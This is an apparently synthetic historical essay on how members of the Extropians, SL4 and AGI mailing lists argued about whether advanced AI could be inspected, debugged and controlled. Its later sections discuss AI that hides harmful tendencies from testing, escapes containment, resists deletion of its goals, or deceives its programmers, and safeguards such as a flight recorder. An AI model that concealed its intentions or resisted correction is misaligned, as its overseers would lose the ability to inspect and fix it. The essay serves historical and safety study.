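# Transparency and control in the Extropians, SL4 and AGI mailing-list debates, and what deep learning showed

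## The three mailing lists and the AI of their time

The Extropians, SL4 and AGI mailing lists were email discussion groups where futurists, programmers and AI researchers argued, from the mid-1990s to about 2010, about machines that could think at least as well as people. On all three lists, some members expected that the makers of such a machine would be able to inspect its knowledge and goals and fix what was wrong, while others thought that any machine intelligent enough to matter would be too complex for anyone to understand this way. Almost all of these debates took place before deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, so both sides were reasoning about machines that nobody had built.

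### How the lists began and ended

The Extropy Institute opened the Extropians email list, the oldest of the three, in 1991. Max More and Tom Bell had founded the nonprofit to promote transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. *A double feature on the Extropians* describes the members as techno-optimist libertarians and lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among them. Members discussed AI among many other subjects, including cryonics, nanotechnology, Mars and politics, and in 1995 some put dates on their predictions.

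By 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a nineteen-year-old regular on the list, wanted something more practical. In a message to Extropians on 5 April, Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a separate list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, as fast as possible. He called Extropians the parent of the new list and passed on three complaints about it: members talked too little about what to do now, nobody talking had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor. He vetted every subscriber and sent anyone who wanted to argue philosophy back to Extropians. (The new list opened on 11 April. The announcement has "March 11th" in one place, and a later chronology repeats the slip.)

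That September, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999), Yudkowsky asked the Extropians how the Extropy Institute and similar bodies had started, who had paid for them and when they had incorporated. He added that readers could surely guess why he wanted to know. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on SL4, his next list, to 6 February 2000. On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated purpose was to create a "Friendly" AI, Yudkowsky's word for one whose goals stay good for humans as it improves itself. He set out the idea in *Creating Friendly AI* the next year. The institute kept recruiting through the lists, and in April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". It renamed itself the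 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky used for how startling a future technology is. An early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the list split off from Extropians so that people could talk coherently about the most shocking ideas, and that AGI soon became the big one. According to the SL4 chat page, the list's server ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute, and there was "considerable overlap" between the people in the two groups' chat rooms. SL4 had different rules, though. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, and he moderated it accordingly. Traffic thinned after a few years, and Yudkowsky's own writing moved to the blog Overcoming Bias, which Hanson started in 2006, and then to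 LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009. By the spring of 2011, one subscriber was asking for SL4 to be formally closed, arguing that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active.

The AGI list belonged to Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had been building AI systems since the 1990s. Its archive shows that it was running by November 2002, when he and James Rogers argued over whether any machine with finite computing power could solve the general problem of intelligence, although Goertzel recalled in an undated post on his website that he started the list in 2004. The archive has long threads as late as December 2013, and Goertzel described the list as still running in that post.

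The name "Artificial General Intelligence" came from a book of chapters that Ben Goertzel was collecting from researchers with ambitious projects. He told Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he thought his working title, "Real AI", was too provocative and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", though Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in passing. Peter Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the same book, explained general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". The contrast was with narrow systems such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess.

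The book also shows how much the three lists' memberships overlapped. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for it and announced the chapter on SL4 on 7 April 2002, then on Extropians two weeks later in *PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). Goertzel was meanwhile looking for staff on SL4, where in May he posted *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (2002), a questionnaire for comparing rival designs. The two men disagreed sharply about how to build a mind, but they read each other's posts, and from 2007 to 2010 Goertzel was director of research at Yudkowsky's institute.

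### What survives of the record

None of the three lists has left a complete and tidy archive, and the worst loss is the early Extropians traffic, which was not archived. In its first years the list admitted only paying members, who had no right to copy posts to anyone else. When a fellow member explained this in June 1999, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied in capitals and compared the loss to the burning of a library. The public archive begins in 1996. For years it was hard to find because the host's settings kept search engines out. In a comment on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a LessWrong timeline of early ideas, the cryptographer Wei Dai said he had made a mirror copy to get round this.

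The easiest way to read the Extropians archive is now an explorer that Boyd Kane built with the AI model Claude (*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, 2026). It first held 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors. Then Adrian Tymes, a member of the original list, pointed out that Extropians had moved to a new platform after technical trouble. Kane added the later archive, which brought the total to about 256,000 messages over some twenty years, though a gap of about a year and a half remains between the two archives. Dates in the archive also need checking. The folder for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, has 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' clocks were wrong.

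The SL4 archive is in better order. An April 2000 reply from Greg A (2000) about a *Washington Post* article still shows the address of the free hosting service the list first used. It also carries a stamp from July 2013, when someone regenerated the archive. In the AGI list's archive, subscribers quoted one another at length, sometimes several replies deep, so it is easy to credit one person with another's words.

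The members who posted most did not necessarily speak for their list, and the amount they wrote is a poor guide to how many others agreed. About a dozen people wrote most of the debates about transparency, whereas some 2,000 wrote to the older Extropians archive alone and an unknown number only read. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, an automatic count that James D. Wilson (1994) forwarded to another list, shows that 21 people posted 24 messages during one quiet spell, and that a single long message made up 18% of the text. On SL4, where Yudkowsky set the topics, silence is even weaker evidence of agreement.

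These are the people whose arguments recur:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a mind that its makers designed from understood principles, with goals they could vouch for.
- Eugene Leitl, a prolific poster on Extropians, expected intelligence to come from simulated evolution on very large computers.
- Hal Finney was a programmer who, as CryptoCoinsNews notes, took part in the early development of the encryption program PGP.
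- Ben Goertzel ran the AGI list and led Novamente, a project to build a general intelligence.
- Michael Wilson, an AI developer on SL4, argued for "causally clean" designs, whose parts interact only in ways that keep the top-level constraints intact.
- Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, held that a mind is a complex system, whose overall behaviour nobody can derive from the rules its parts follow.
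- Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that machines learn their values from human happiness.
- Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, argued on the AGI list that a working AI would be opaque.
- Mark Waser, also on the AGI list, saw no reason why intelligence should require opacity and told Mahoney so bluntly.
- James Ratcliff was Mahoney's correspondent in the 2006 exchange on how a machine should store knowledge.

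### The kinds of AI they had in mind

Many people on these lists pictured AI as a program that somebody writes. In symbolic AI, the oldest tradition, the program stores its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and draws conclusions by applying rules of logic. The best-known example was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its staff spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand. Given "every dog is an animal" and "Rex is a dog", such a system derives that Rex is an animal. If someone has entered "every whale is a fish", a programmer can search for the sentence and delete it.

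Each expert system applied the same idea to one field. Engineers interviewed specialists, such as doctors, and wrote down what they heard as several hundred if-then rules. Some of these programs could also list the rules behind a conclusion, an early example of a program explaining its conclusions. Both kinds of system were brittle because they contained only what somebody had thought to enter.

Bayesian methods handle uncertain knowledge. They rest on a formula for revising a belief H in the light of evidence E:

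P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test flags 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 people, the test flags 90 who are ill and 891 who are healthy, so a person with a positive result has about a 9% chance of being ill. A Bayesian network links many such calculations in a diagram of causes and effects. When people draw up the diagram, each number has a label they can read, which was part of the appeal for anyone who wanted an AI they could inspect.

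With a genetic algorithm, the programmer writes a way to score candidate solutions and generates a population of random ones. The computer scores them, discards the worst, copies the best with small random changes, splices pairs together, and repeats this for thousands of generations. The result may work very well without anyone having written it or knowing why it works.

A neural network is a web of simple units joined by numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function, so that its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where b is an adjustable offset. At first the weights are random and the network's answers are worthless. Training means showing it an example, measuring the error E in its answer, working out how E would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moving every weight a small step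 in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the step size. Repeating the step millions of times can produce a network that gives good answers to examples outside its training data.

Even a toy example shows why such a system is hard to interpret. Suppose a network with five inputs, three middle units and five outputs is trained to reproduce its inputs. All the information must pass through the three middle units, so they come to hold a compressed summary of the data. Anyone can print out the network's thirty weights, but no programmer decided what the three units stand for, and the printout doesn't show it. To find out, a researcher has to experiment on the network, much as one would on an animal's brain.

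In the early 2000s, few people on the lists expected much from neural networks alone. In *Patterns and intelligence*, posted to SL4 in April, Yudkowsky (2002) grouped them with evolution and search trees as processes that can be applied to anything but usually solve only a tiny fraction of special cases. That October, James Rogers (2002) responded to a new book's argument that intelligent behaviour must be learned because nobody can program it. In *Re: New Singularity-relevant book*, he called the claim "nonsensical" and said that a machine must already be intelligent before it can learn anything.

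### What changed after 2012

The networks of that period were small. Deep learning uses largely the same method, with many more layers, far more data and much faster chips. The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered an image-recognition contest with a network of about 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years, networks had displaced hand-built methods in speech recognition and translation too. Large language models followed. Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights.

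This removed a choice that the lists' members had taken for granted. They had compared knowledge representations, the data structures in which a system stores knowledge, and asked which one a builder should pick. A language model has no separate store of facts that its makers wrote and can look up. Training encodes its grammar, its knowledge of whales and its habits of politeness in the same weights.

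### Four questions in one word

"Transparency" covered several properties on the lists, and an answer about one of them settles little about the others.

The most literal question is whether the makers can read the system, which means working out its knowledge, goals or future behavior from its internal state. People can read Cyc's sentences individually, though reading a million of them is much harder. Writing to Ratcliff in 2006, Mahoney gave document search as his example of a system that can't be read this way. The search program ranks documents by how often they contain the words of the query, giving more weight to rare words. It contains no theory to read, since its model of language is "just the documents themselves". He concluded that builders would have to rely on black-box testing, which means judging a system only by its outputs for chosen inputs.

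Whether the makers can correct the system is a separate matter. A system is debuggable if they can trace a wrong belief or action to a cause inside it and fix it there. Someone might read every rule in an expert system and still not foresee how changing one would affect the rest. A developer can often train an unwanted behavior out of a network without finding where it came from, but this is a kind of correction rather than debugging.

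A machine's explanation of why it did something is useful for control only if it is faithful, meaning that the stated reason actually caused the action. People often give sincere but mistaken reasons for their own behaviour, and a machine that talks fluently could do the same.

The last question is whether outsiders can see what a project's builders are doing. Goertzel (2002) advertised for help on SL4 in *New Novamente team members sought*, where he said that the mathematical design filled a 300-page manuscript, which he had not published. His own team could study the design, while everyone else on the list had to take his word for what was in it. By contrast, when a company publishes all the weights of a large network, anyone can download the system, but even its makers cannot read it.

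## Whether a mind should be designed or evolved

From 1998 to 2001, Yudkowsky and Leitl argued on the Extropians list about how to make a machine that thinks. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to work out how a mind functions and then write one, while Leitl wanted to breed one by simulated evolution. Both men tended to treat three separate claims as one: that a method would work, that people could understand what it produced, and that the product would be safe. Leitl thought that evolution would work, but that its products would be very dangerous and opaque, by which he meant that nobody could tell how they worked.

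### Yudkowsky's plan for a mind that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky's side of the argument came from *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long web document that he kept revising. Yudkowsky (1998) announced the half-finished first version on 7 September in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* and credited Max More with provoking it. More was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead straight to something far more intelligent. Yudkowsky's answer was the "seed AI", a program that people write and that then improves its own code.

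In a companion page, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described the feedback he expected. A more intelligent program can write more efficient code for itself, and more efficient code makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. In a simplified version of the argument, a gain in intelligence of size G leads, through better code, to a further gain of r × G, which leads to another, and so on:

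total gain = G × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …)

If r is 0.5, the gains total 2G and progress stops there. If r is 1 or more, the gains continue as long as r stays that high. Yudkowsky thought the program would stall unless it understood its own architecture, meaning what each part does and how the parts fit together. Without that understanding, it could speed up its existing routines but couldn't invent new abilities. He cited EURISKO as a precedent, an earlier program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb but could not program itself to handle new domains.

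This is why he objected to neural networks. On 10 September, list member Joe Jenkins asked whether "designing" a mind meant evolving one with genetic algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that it didn't, and that someone had to work out what the brain does and then deliberately program it. Jenkins also asked why an evolved mind would be any easier to untangle than a natural one. Yudkowsky agreed that it wouldn't be, and said that was why his document called neural networks a last resort. He said people could attach a pocket calculator to a tangled mind but couldn't make "basic improvements" to it. In another message that day, he added that neural networks hadn't solved the problem of association either, because picking out the features that similar things share was far more complex than anything the networks did at the time.

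The transparency Yudkowsky had in mind was mostly meant to help the AI understand itself. In late 1998 he told Leitl that the first AIs able to program would probably be incomprehensible to people. So the makers would understand the mind while they were writing it, but at some point they would stop being able to follow it, even though it would understand itself.

Yudkowsky did want the programmers to start from full understanding. In June 2000 he said the document was meant to let them know what they were doing as they wrote each line, though he left open which layers of the mind they would code and which they would train. A year later, in *Milestones for GISAI*, posted to SL4, Yudkowsky (2001) gave as an early milestone a single "choreographed" thought, which the team would have worked out in advance, with nothing spontaneous or emergent about it.

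### Leitl's case for evolution

In the late 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky decided that the two of them were arguing from incompatible assumptions and listed both sets. By his account, Leitl believed that:

- the future would contain many competing minds with conflicting goals;
- evolution was nearly always the best way to get something robust and efficient;
- anything designed was fragile, at every level of intelligence, because the failure of one part could bring down the whole.

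Yudkowsky held that evolution was the best method only where no intelligence was available. He agreed that human designs were fragile, but attributed this to people thinking slowly and attending to one thing at a time, which an AI would not have to do. He also believed that as minds became more intelligent, their goals would converge on objectively correct ones, so there would be no competition. That last assumption explains why safety hardly came up in the 1998 exchange, since nobody would need to read a mind's goals to check them if intelligence alone made them good.

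He conceded much of Leitl's point about fragility. He compared human designs to Lego, with a sensible overall plan but weak joints, and evolved programs to an arch of tightly packed wood splinters, stronger in any given section but upside down.

Leitl put his view most bluntly on 1 September 1999, in a reply to Billy Brown. Brown had suggested that AI would advance slowly if intelligence needed opaque data structures, and very fast if an AI could understand its own operation. Leitl rejected the connection. He argued that evolution produced sentient creatures without being sentient, so neither the builder nor the mind itself has to know how the mind works. He wrote that human-coded AI would "never become relevant". People would still have to provide the "boundary conditions for emergence", but would never code the whole thing by hand.

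The argument resumed in May 2000, when Yudkowsky (2000) released a new version of the document in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." Four days later Leitl answered that an evolutionary process writes opaque code but typically does much better than a human programmer. Because a random change to a machine-code program usually crashes it, he said he would first evolve the mutation procedure itself, in a population of programs that modify one another, until some of them could change code without breaking it. He expected evolution to go much more smoothly after that.

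That October he posted a fuller recipe that used networks of simple units, each with some internal state and able to affect the units it connects to. An artificial genome would encode how the units behave, how they are connected at the start and how mutation itself works. He estimated that about a thousand signal-processing chips could hold a billion of these small units. He called the recipe preliminary and had not tried it. His evidence was the human brain and some small electronic circuits produced in laboratory experiments.

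### A circuit that worked for unknown reasons

Leitl did not say whose circuits he meant, but a description he had given in late 1998 closely matches an experiment by Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex. Leitl had described a tangle of about a hundred cells, full of feedback loops, that exploited undocumented analog effects of the silicon. He spoke of recognising words, though, while Thompson's circuit only had to tell two tones apart.

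In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can reconfigure. The chip is a grid of small cells, and bits in its memory determine what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes input from. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to specify. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this trivial, but Thompson supplied none. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions, because each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the cycles it had to measure.

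He began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played five bursts of each tone in random order and measured the output voltage over each burst. Leaving out a constant factor, the score was:

score = | k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) |

Thompson chose k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer made the other 49 by splicing strings from the previous generation, favouring high scorers, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits per string. Each test took five seconds, and the whole run of about 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

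The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whichever tone came in. By generation 650 the best one was beginning to treat the tones differently, by 3,500 its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and around 4,100 the last stray spikes disappeared. The search took about 250,000 tests in a space of some 10⁵⁴² possible configurations. It worked much better than guessing because, although the mutations were random, selection built on every small improvement.

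Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. He froze cells at constant values to see which ones mattered and found that 32 were enough. A few of these had no connected path to the output, but freezing them still made the circuit perform worse. They must have been influencing their neighbours some other way, perhaps through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The cells also didn't behave as the logic gates their manufacturer intended. Thompson could read all 1,800 bits of the design, but a circuit diagram drawn from them left out part of what made the circuit work.

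He also explained why engineers' designs are easier to follow. Nobody can solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon in a chip at once, so engineers break a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at each higher level. These restrictions make the design readable, but they also rule out most of the circuits the chip could form, including some very compact ones. In this case, Leitl was right to link opacity with performance, since both came from dropping the restrictions.

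Thompson's experiment gives less support to Leitl's claim that evolved systems are robust. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the run, but began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population was nearly perfect there, however, and a hundred more generations restored full performance. Thompson proposed testing future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that evolution would have to find designs that worked on all of them. He thought it reasonable to say that his circuit used much less silicon than a human engineer would have needed, but admitted that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong. Leitl conceded in the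 same May 2000 message that the method did not yet scale to complex tasks.

Researchers later worked out part of how the circuit works. Their tests showed that it goes completely still while the input is high and then, within 200 billionths of a second of the input dropping, responds correctly to how long it was high. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could do this. The most likely cause was a slow build-up of charge somewhere in the silicon, but nobody could confirm it. The researchers did learn how the rest of the circuit turns this tiny effect into a steady output, and that the unconnected cells matter because they lie next to wires where the timing is critical. They could also answer an important safety question without fully understanding the circuit. Because every cycle resets it, they concluded that it was very unlikely to go wrong after a long period of normal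 running.

### Finney's objection to the code-reading module

Hal Finney questioned Yudkowsky's plan to give the seed AI a "codic cortex", a module that would let it perceive code the way people perceive shapes. On 20 May 2000, he compared this to the watchmakers in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's Motie novels, animals that improve machines by instinct. Let loose on a human spaceship, they rebuild a coffee maker to make perfect coffee, though they have never tasted any. Finney found this absurd, because improving a device requires understanding what it is for. He thought a code module could make local improvements, as existing compilers did, but that anything more would take a deep understanding of the code's purpose, which "an unintelligent brain fragment" could not have.

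Several members tried to answer him. Dan Fabulich said that the rest of the mind would give the module its tasks. He quoted Yudkowsky's document, which described intelligence as many modules with separate jobs. On that view, an AI could improve one module by a clear measure without facing the vague goal of becoming more intelligent. Michael Wiik suggested that the watchmakers might make tiny adjustments and see how the humans reacted. Billy Brown pictured a growing set of programming tools, including genetic algorithms. He wrote that the AI would eventually produce "incomprehensibly complex machine code" far faster than a person could.

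Yudkowsky (2000) himself replied on 24 May, in *What is a codic cortex?*, that the module would see code rather than write it, much as the visual cortex sees edges without knowing that a sharp edge is useful. It might run each line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones to work out what the line does. Higher layers would then form concepts such as "this program plays tic-tac-toe", and only after that could the AI think about improving the program.

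This clears up the misunderstanding about the module but doesn't solve Finney's problem, since the higher layers now have to understand purposes and nobody knew how to build layers that could. Even Fabulich, who was defending the plan, sometimes wondered whether it amounted to saying that transhuman AI would be easy once people had written an AI by hand.

Wiik's answer was better, as Thompson's circuit shows. Thompson wrote the purpose into the scoring formula, and a long series of small changes produced the circuit without anything in the process understanding tones. Finney was right that the purpose has to come from somewhere, but whatever makes the improvements doesn't need to understand it, provided that somebody can measure success. Measuring it well took some effort even for two tones. In earlier attempts Thompson scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and those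 attempts failed.

### Leitl's challenge

By the autumn of 2000 the argument had turned to safety. On 6 September Leitl rejected J. R. Molloy's suggestion that people could breed AIs and terminate the unfriendly ones. He cited undecidability, meaning that no general procedure can work out what every possible program will do. He also argued that containment would fail because useful AIs would spread, and in large enough numbers and over enough time they would either reveal a hidden malignant tendency or mutate into something dangerous.

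He was equally critical of the alternative. In *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, posted on 18 September, Leitl (2000) asked how Yudkowsky could predict the growth of a self-improving core through many orders of magnitude, and guarantee that it obeyed its constraints at every step, when nobody knew what the final result would look like. He asked how one piece of code could formally predict another's behaviour in all circumstances, given Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of formal proof. He also asked how human programmers could write a seed AI at all without evolutionary algorithms. He told Yudkowsky that he wanted proof, not "nebulous goals".

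Yudkowsky replied the same day that he did not intend to predict the core's growth or prove anything formally. He could not predict the molecular behaviour of a skyscraper either, he said, but he could tell one from a hut. He argued that if people aimed for the middle of the range of friendly minds, difficulties about where the range ended would not matter. He saw three possibilities: the AI would be friendly, it would be unfriendly, or he had "failed to understand What's Going On". All else being equal, he said, it should be friendly. He called evolution design with zero intelligence, and saw no reason for a seed AI to test millions of random changes when it could test millions of intelligent ones.

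Neither man had a good argument. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every program, but programmers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they wrote with a proof in mind. Undecidability is therefore a bigger problem for Leitl's evolved code than for Yudkowsky's designed code. Yudkowsky's skyscraper comparison was weak because a skyscraper doesn't redesign itself. Anyone can also recognise a skyscraper by looking, but he offered no comparable way to recognise a friendly mind. His point about intelligent mutations assumed that a seed AI already existed, but Leitl had asked how people would build the first one.

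On 15 October Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on the list, agreed with Leitl that evolved code would not be brittle, but expected it to be harder to validate and extend. He asked how anyone could evolve an operating system or a traffic controller "that you trust". He added that even if people guided the process, they would need skill and good ways to examine messy code.

Leitl had meanwhile come to favour a temporary halt to AI work, a position he said he would once never have dreamed of holding. He had asked Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, director of the Singularity Institute, to reconsider whether they would really end up with what they were trying to build, especially if they ever used evolutionary programming. On 2 October Atkins pointed out that Leitl's position was awkward, because it was Leitl's own field that might open Pandora's box, whereas the institute had no plans to use evolutionary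 programming. The two sides agreed more than their tone suggested, since both thought that evolving a mind was more dangerous than designing one.

### The brain as evidence

Nobody had built either kind of mind, so both sides argued from the brain. Damien Sullivan doubted that an evolved AI would lead to runaway self-improvement, because it would be a cryptic mess even to itself. Leitl replied in May 2001 that it would be a whole population of cryptic messes, all modifying their own code and hardware. He called the brain "a mess" and thought it showed that messy design can go a very long way, with no obvious limits to scaling. He saw nothing in it to encourage people who liked clean designs.

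Sullivan answered that the brain was "modular, or at least specialized", with one region key to recognising faces and others to different parts of language. He cited Steven Pinker's book *Words and Rules*, in which Pinker infers from people's mistakes with irregular past tenses that the mind uses grammatical rules as well as memory. He added that ordinary chess players who misremember a position tend to put a piece one square off. Grandmasters misplace pieces by more but preserve the balance of the game, which suggests that they remember the position in terms of higher-level concepts. Sullivan concluded that selection could work on raw bits but would be faster working on structures like these.

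The two positions are compatible. Sullivan granted that the brain's parts probably have no clean interfaces, and a system can have specialised regions even if no one can take one out and edit it. Specialisation gives a researcher somewhere to start looking. Yudkowsky's programmers needed much more, since they had to know what every part did before they wrote it.

### What carries over to trained networks

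In deep learning, programmers don't write a network's weights, and the usual training method doesn't evolve them through random mutation. Thompson's computer got only a score from each test, so it had to try random changes to find ones that raised the score. Gradient descent, which deep learning uses to adjust the weights, instead calculates which way to change each one. This makes it practical to train billions of weights at once, whereas Leitl's method had stalled at simple tasks.

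Leitl was right that people would not build powerful AI by coding it all by hand. They instead choose the data, the network's layout and the measure of error, and "boundary conditions" is a fair description of those choices. He was also right that the result would be opaque, although researchers have since worked out some of how these systems work inside. He was wrong to call evolution the only general method known to work. In May 2001 he said he would build a chess program by giving a neural network the 8-by-8 board as input and evolving a large population of players against one another, but that neither the hardware nor the technique existed. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman chess in 2017, also used a neural network and learned by playing against itself, but it trained the network by gradient descent instead of evolution and combined it with a search through possible moves.

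Yudkowsky's idea that a better-informed search would beat blind mutation has held up, though the information comes from calculus rather than from a designer who understands the mind. Such a search, which he considered a last resort, became the standard method. He was wrong that nobody could make basic improvements to a mind without first untangling how it works. Developers change the data, the size or the training program and train a new network without knowing how the old one worked. Self-knowledge would also involve something different for a language model, which can read the program that trained it but can't find its abilities there, because they are in its weights.

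Matt Gingell came closer than either of them to describing what happened. On 20 May 2000, in the thread about Yudkowsky's new version, he argued that there was a general algorithm for extracting patterns from raw data. Shown the strings "ab", "aab" and "abbb", it would conclude that the rule was some a's followed by some b's. It would choose the smallest theory that covered the examples and generalised no further than it had to. Developers now rely on one general training procedure to find patterns in enormous amounts of text, though they don't explicitly look for the smallest theory.

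The safety arguments that still apply are mostly warnings. Leitl's objection to culling applies to any method that selects systems by their behavior, because a harmful tendency that doesn't show up in testing survives the selection. Sandberg's question about trust also applies, because developers still lack a reliable way to examine what a network has learned, even if it passes every test they think of.

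## Whether an AI's goals could be made readable and guaranteed

Programmers who cannot work out what a finished mind wants might instead build one whose goals they know from the start. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out such a plan for the Singularity Institute at almost book length. Every goal in the design had a reason, and a programmer could in theory trace the reasons back to a single ultimate goal. By 2005 the plan's supporters had a more ambitious aim, a technical argument that an AI's goals would stay within bounds however often it rewrote itself. Richard Loosemore told them on SL4 that nobody could guarantee this for a really intelligent machine, and Michael Wilson defended the attempt.

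### Goals with a single source

Yudkowsky distinguished supergoals, which the AI values for their own sake, from subgoals, which it values only because it expects them to lead to a supergoal. A Friendly AI would have one supergoal, Friendliness, which he described loosely as benefiting people and not harming them. Self-improvement would be a subgoal, because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good. A goal that didn't lead to Friendliness would have no value to the AI, so Friendliness would not have to overrule harmful goals.

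He called a goal system "cleanly causal" if someone could describe it completely in terms of decisions, supergoals and beliefs. A subgoal is then just a belief about what leads to what. In simplified form, the value of an action B that might bring about a desirable result A is:

value of B = P(B leads to A) × value of A − cost of B

Yudkowsky's worked example is an AI that wants a loud noise and has a camera, a microphone and a computer monitor. During a thunderstorm it notices that bright flashes come just before loud noises. It knows nothing about lightning, so it supposes, with 80% confidence, that the flashes cause the noises. It can make a flash of its own by lighting up the monitor. Suppose that the noise is worth 100, that using the monitor costs 1, and that a flash brings a noise 95% of the time if the hypothesis is true. The value of flashing is then:

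0.80 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75

The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Silence was unlikely if the hypothesis was true (5%) and certain if it was false, so the AI's confidence drops to:

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 1) ≈ 0.17

Flashing is now worth only about 15, which is still enough for another try. After a second silence the confidence is about 1%, the value falls just below zero, and the AI stops. (These figures leave out the small chance that real lightning strikes at the same moment, which Yudkowsky included.)

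A programmer can find out why the monitor is flashing by tracing the chain from the flash to the noise and finding the mistaken belief that links them. Correcting that belief is enough to stop the flashing, because the AI has no separate goal of flashing. Yudkowsky compared this with a system in which value spreads between things that occur together. Such a system would come to value flashes themselves and keep making them even if no noise followed. In a complete Friendly AI, the goal of making noise would also need a reason, and the chain of reasons would end at Friendliness.

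### How the programmers would correct it

A young AI would not know that curiosity is worth having, so the programmers would tell it. Yudkowsky called such a statement an affirmation, and the AI would treat the typed sentence as evidence. In his example, the AI starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to say so 90% of the time if it is true, and only once in 10,000 times if it is false. When they do say so, its confidence becomes:

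(0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999

One affirmation from the programmers is nearly enough to convince the AI, mainly because it thinks false affirmations are so rare. The programmers therefore have to be honest. If one in five of their "99% certain" statements turned out to be wrong, the AI would learn to read "99%" as 80%. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular, since the AI's trust in the programmers also comes from what they tell it. He thought the AI could check their record, but admitted that if it had reason to think affirmations worthless, any amount of reassurance might not change its mind.

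Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its supergoals as open to correction as well. An AI that is certain of three supergoals has a reason to stop anyone from deleting one, because it expects that its future self would then pursue only two. His solution was for the AI to hold its supergoals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is and to take the programmers' corrections as evidence, so that accepting a correction would serve its goal. He thought the AI would also need to allow that its makers might have made mistakes in its code, because new evidence about goals can't repair a fault in the code that handles them.

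All this depended on the AI's cooperation. Yudkowsky rejected built-in prohibitions, because a self-modifying AI would eventually notice any rule that didn't follow from its own goals and remove it. If the AI doesn't want to be Friendly, he wrote, "you've already lost." (Bill Hibbard criticised the institute's guidelines on other grounds.)

### What the programmers expected to read

*Creating Friendly AI* uses easy-to-read diagrams, with a labelled box for each goal and a number on each arrow. Yudkowsky warned that they resembled the AI's thoughts only as closely as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. A box labelled with a goal might stand for a complex of memories and generalised experiences, which the programmers would need help to see.

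The AI would provide some of that help by following a rule never to hide its actions or thoughts from the programmers. It would have a reason to follow this rule, because programmers who can see its mistakes can correct them and make it Friendlier. It would also understand that a future version of itself that wanted to hide something had probably gone wrong, so it could help build safeguards against that version in advance.

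One safeguard was a "flight recorder", which would store every input to the AI with its exact timing. If the hardware was fully deterministic, the programmers could use the recording to reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. They might not yet be able to interpret that state, but an AI that planned to deceive them would have to hide its intentions from every tool that people might invent later. Replaying the AI's whole run would take as much computing as the original, and Yudkowsky didn't expect the institute to be able to afford a recorder at first.

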